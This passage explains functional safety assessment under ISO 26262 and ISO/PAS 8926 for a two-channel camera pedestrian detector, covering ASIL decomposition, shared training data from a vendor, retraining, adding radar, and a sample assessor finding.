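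Acceptance with conditions suits weaknesses that would not change the decision. The assessor might require logs for all new footage and a fresh search whenever the developer retrains a channel. Under ISO/PAS 8926, the developer should similarly keep the supporting evidence up to date as part of the safety case. A condition should not postpone evidence on which the decomposition depends. *Assessment of functional safety according to ISO 26262:2018*, a guide by the consultancy Kugler Maag, states that a product with ASIL C or D requirements needs a positive assessment report for each release. A plan to find out next year who labelled the frames is hardly a rationale for missing a requirement. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018), a developer who does not meet a requirement must either show through planned tailoring that it does not apply or provide a rationale for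 the non-compliance, which someone then evaluates.

Retraining channel B on only its 600,000 documented frames removes the vendor's data, which is a quarter of the training set. Channel B may then miss more pedestrians, but the two channels can still miss fewer together. If channel B's miss rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000 and its failures became independent of channel A's, both channels would miss the same pedestrian 1.5 times in a million. That is well below the average of about 5 in a million after the stronger check. The developer must start the retraining from random or documented weights, because continuing from the current network would preserve some of what it learned from the vendor's frames.

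A different sensing channel can limit the harm even if the cameras share data. If a radar missed one in 100 of the pedestrians that both cameras miss, it would reduce joint failures in the bad case from 0.0001 to 0.000001. The developer has to measure the radar's miss rate on pedestrians the cameras miss, because the same people may be difficult to detect by radar. A learned radar detector could also bring back the problem of shared data if its training labels came from the camera images.

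The 2011 edition of Part 9, which ISO has since withdrawn, allows the developer to achieve sufficient independence through software, hardware or system-level measures, so adding a sensor is a legitimate remedy. It also notes that decomposition generally does not apply to the element that selects or switches between channels. A component that chooses between the camera and radar outputs would therefore normally keep the full ASIL D.

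If the developer cannot establish independence, both channels return to the original ASIL D under the inheritance rule. Switching to another permitted split, such as D(D) plus QM(D), does not help, because every split requires sufficiently independent elements. Stricter development does not automatically correct a labelling mistake that both channels learned. The developer still has to find and fix it, but the safety case no longer relies on independence to justify a lower ASIL.

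### A model finding

The assessor's conclusion should give the reasons in words along with any figures. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a major strategic failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated how little they knew, while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. For the vendor's frames, with a clean result from the stronger check, a finding might read:

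The evidence supports the claim that channels A and B do not materially share images. Channel A's log shows no purchase from the vendor, and a search that detected 90 per cent of planted test material found no material overlap. Because the log and the search rely on the same file list, the assessor gives them no more weight together than the log has alone. The evidence does not support the claim that different teams labelled the two datasets, because no record identifies the vendor's annotators and the search could not identify them. The assessor therefore does not accept the B(D) plus B(D) decomposition for this release. The developer may resubmit the decomposition after either removing the vendor's frames or having a new team relabel them, and then retraining channel B from documented starting weights. Otherwise, both channels must meet ASIL D.
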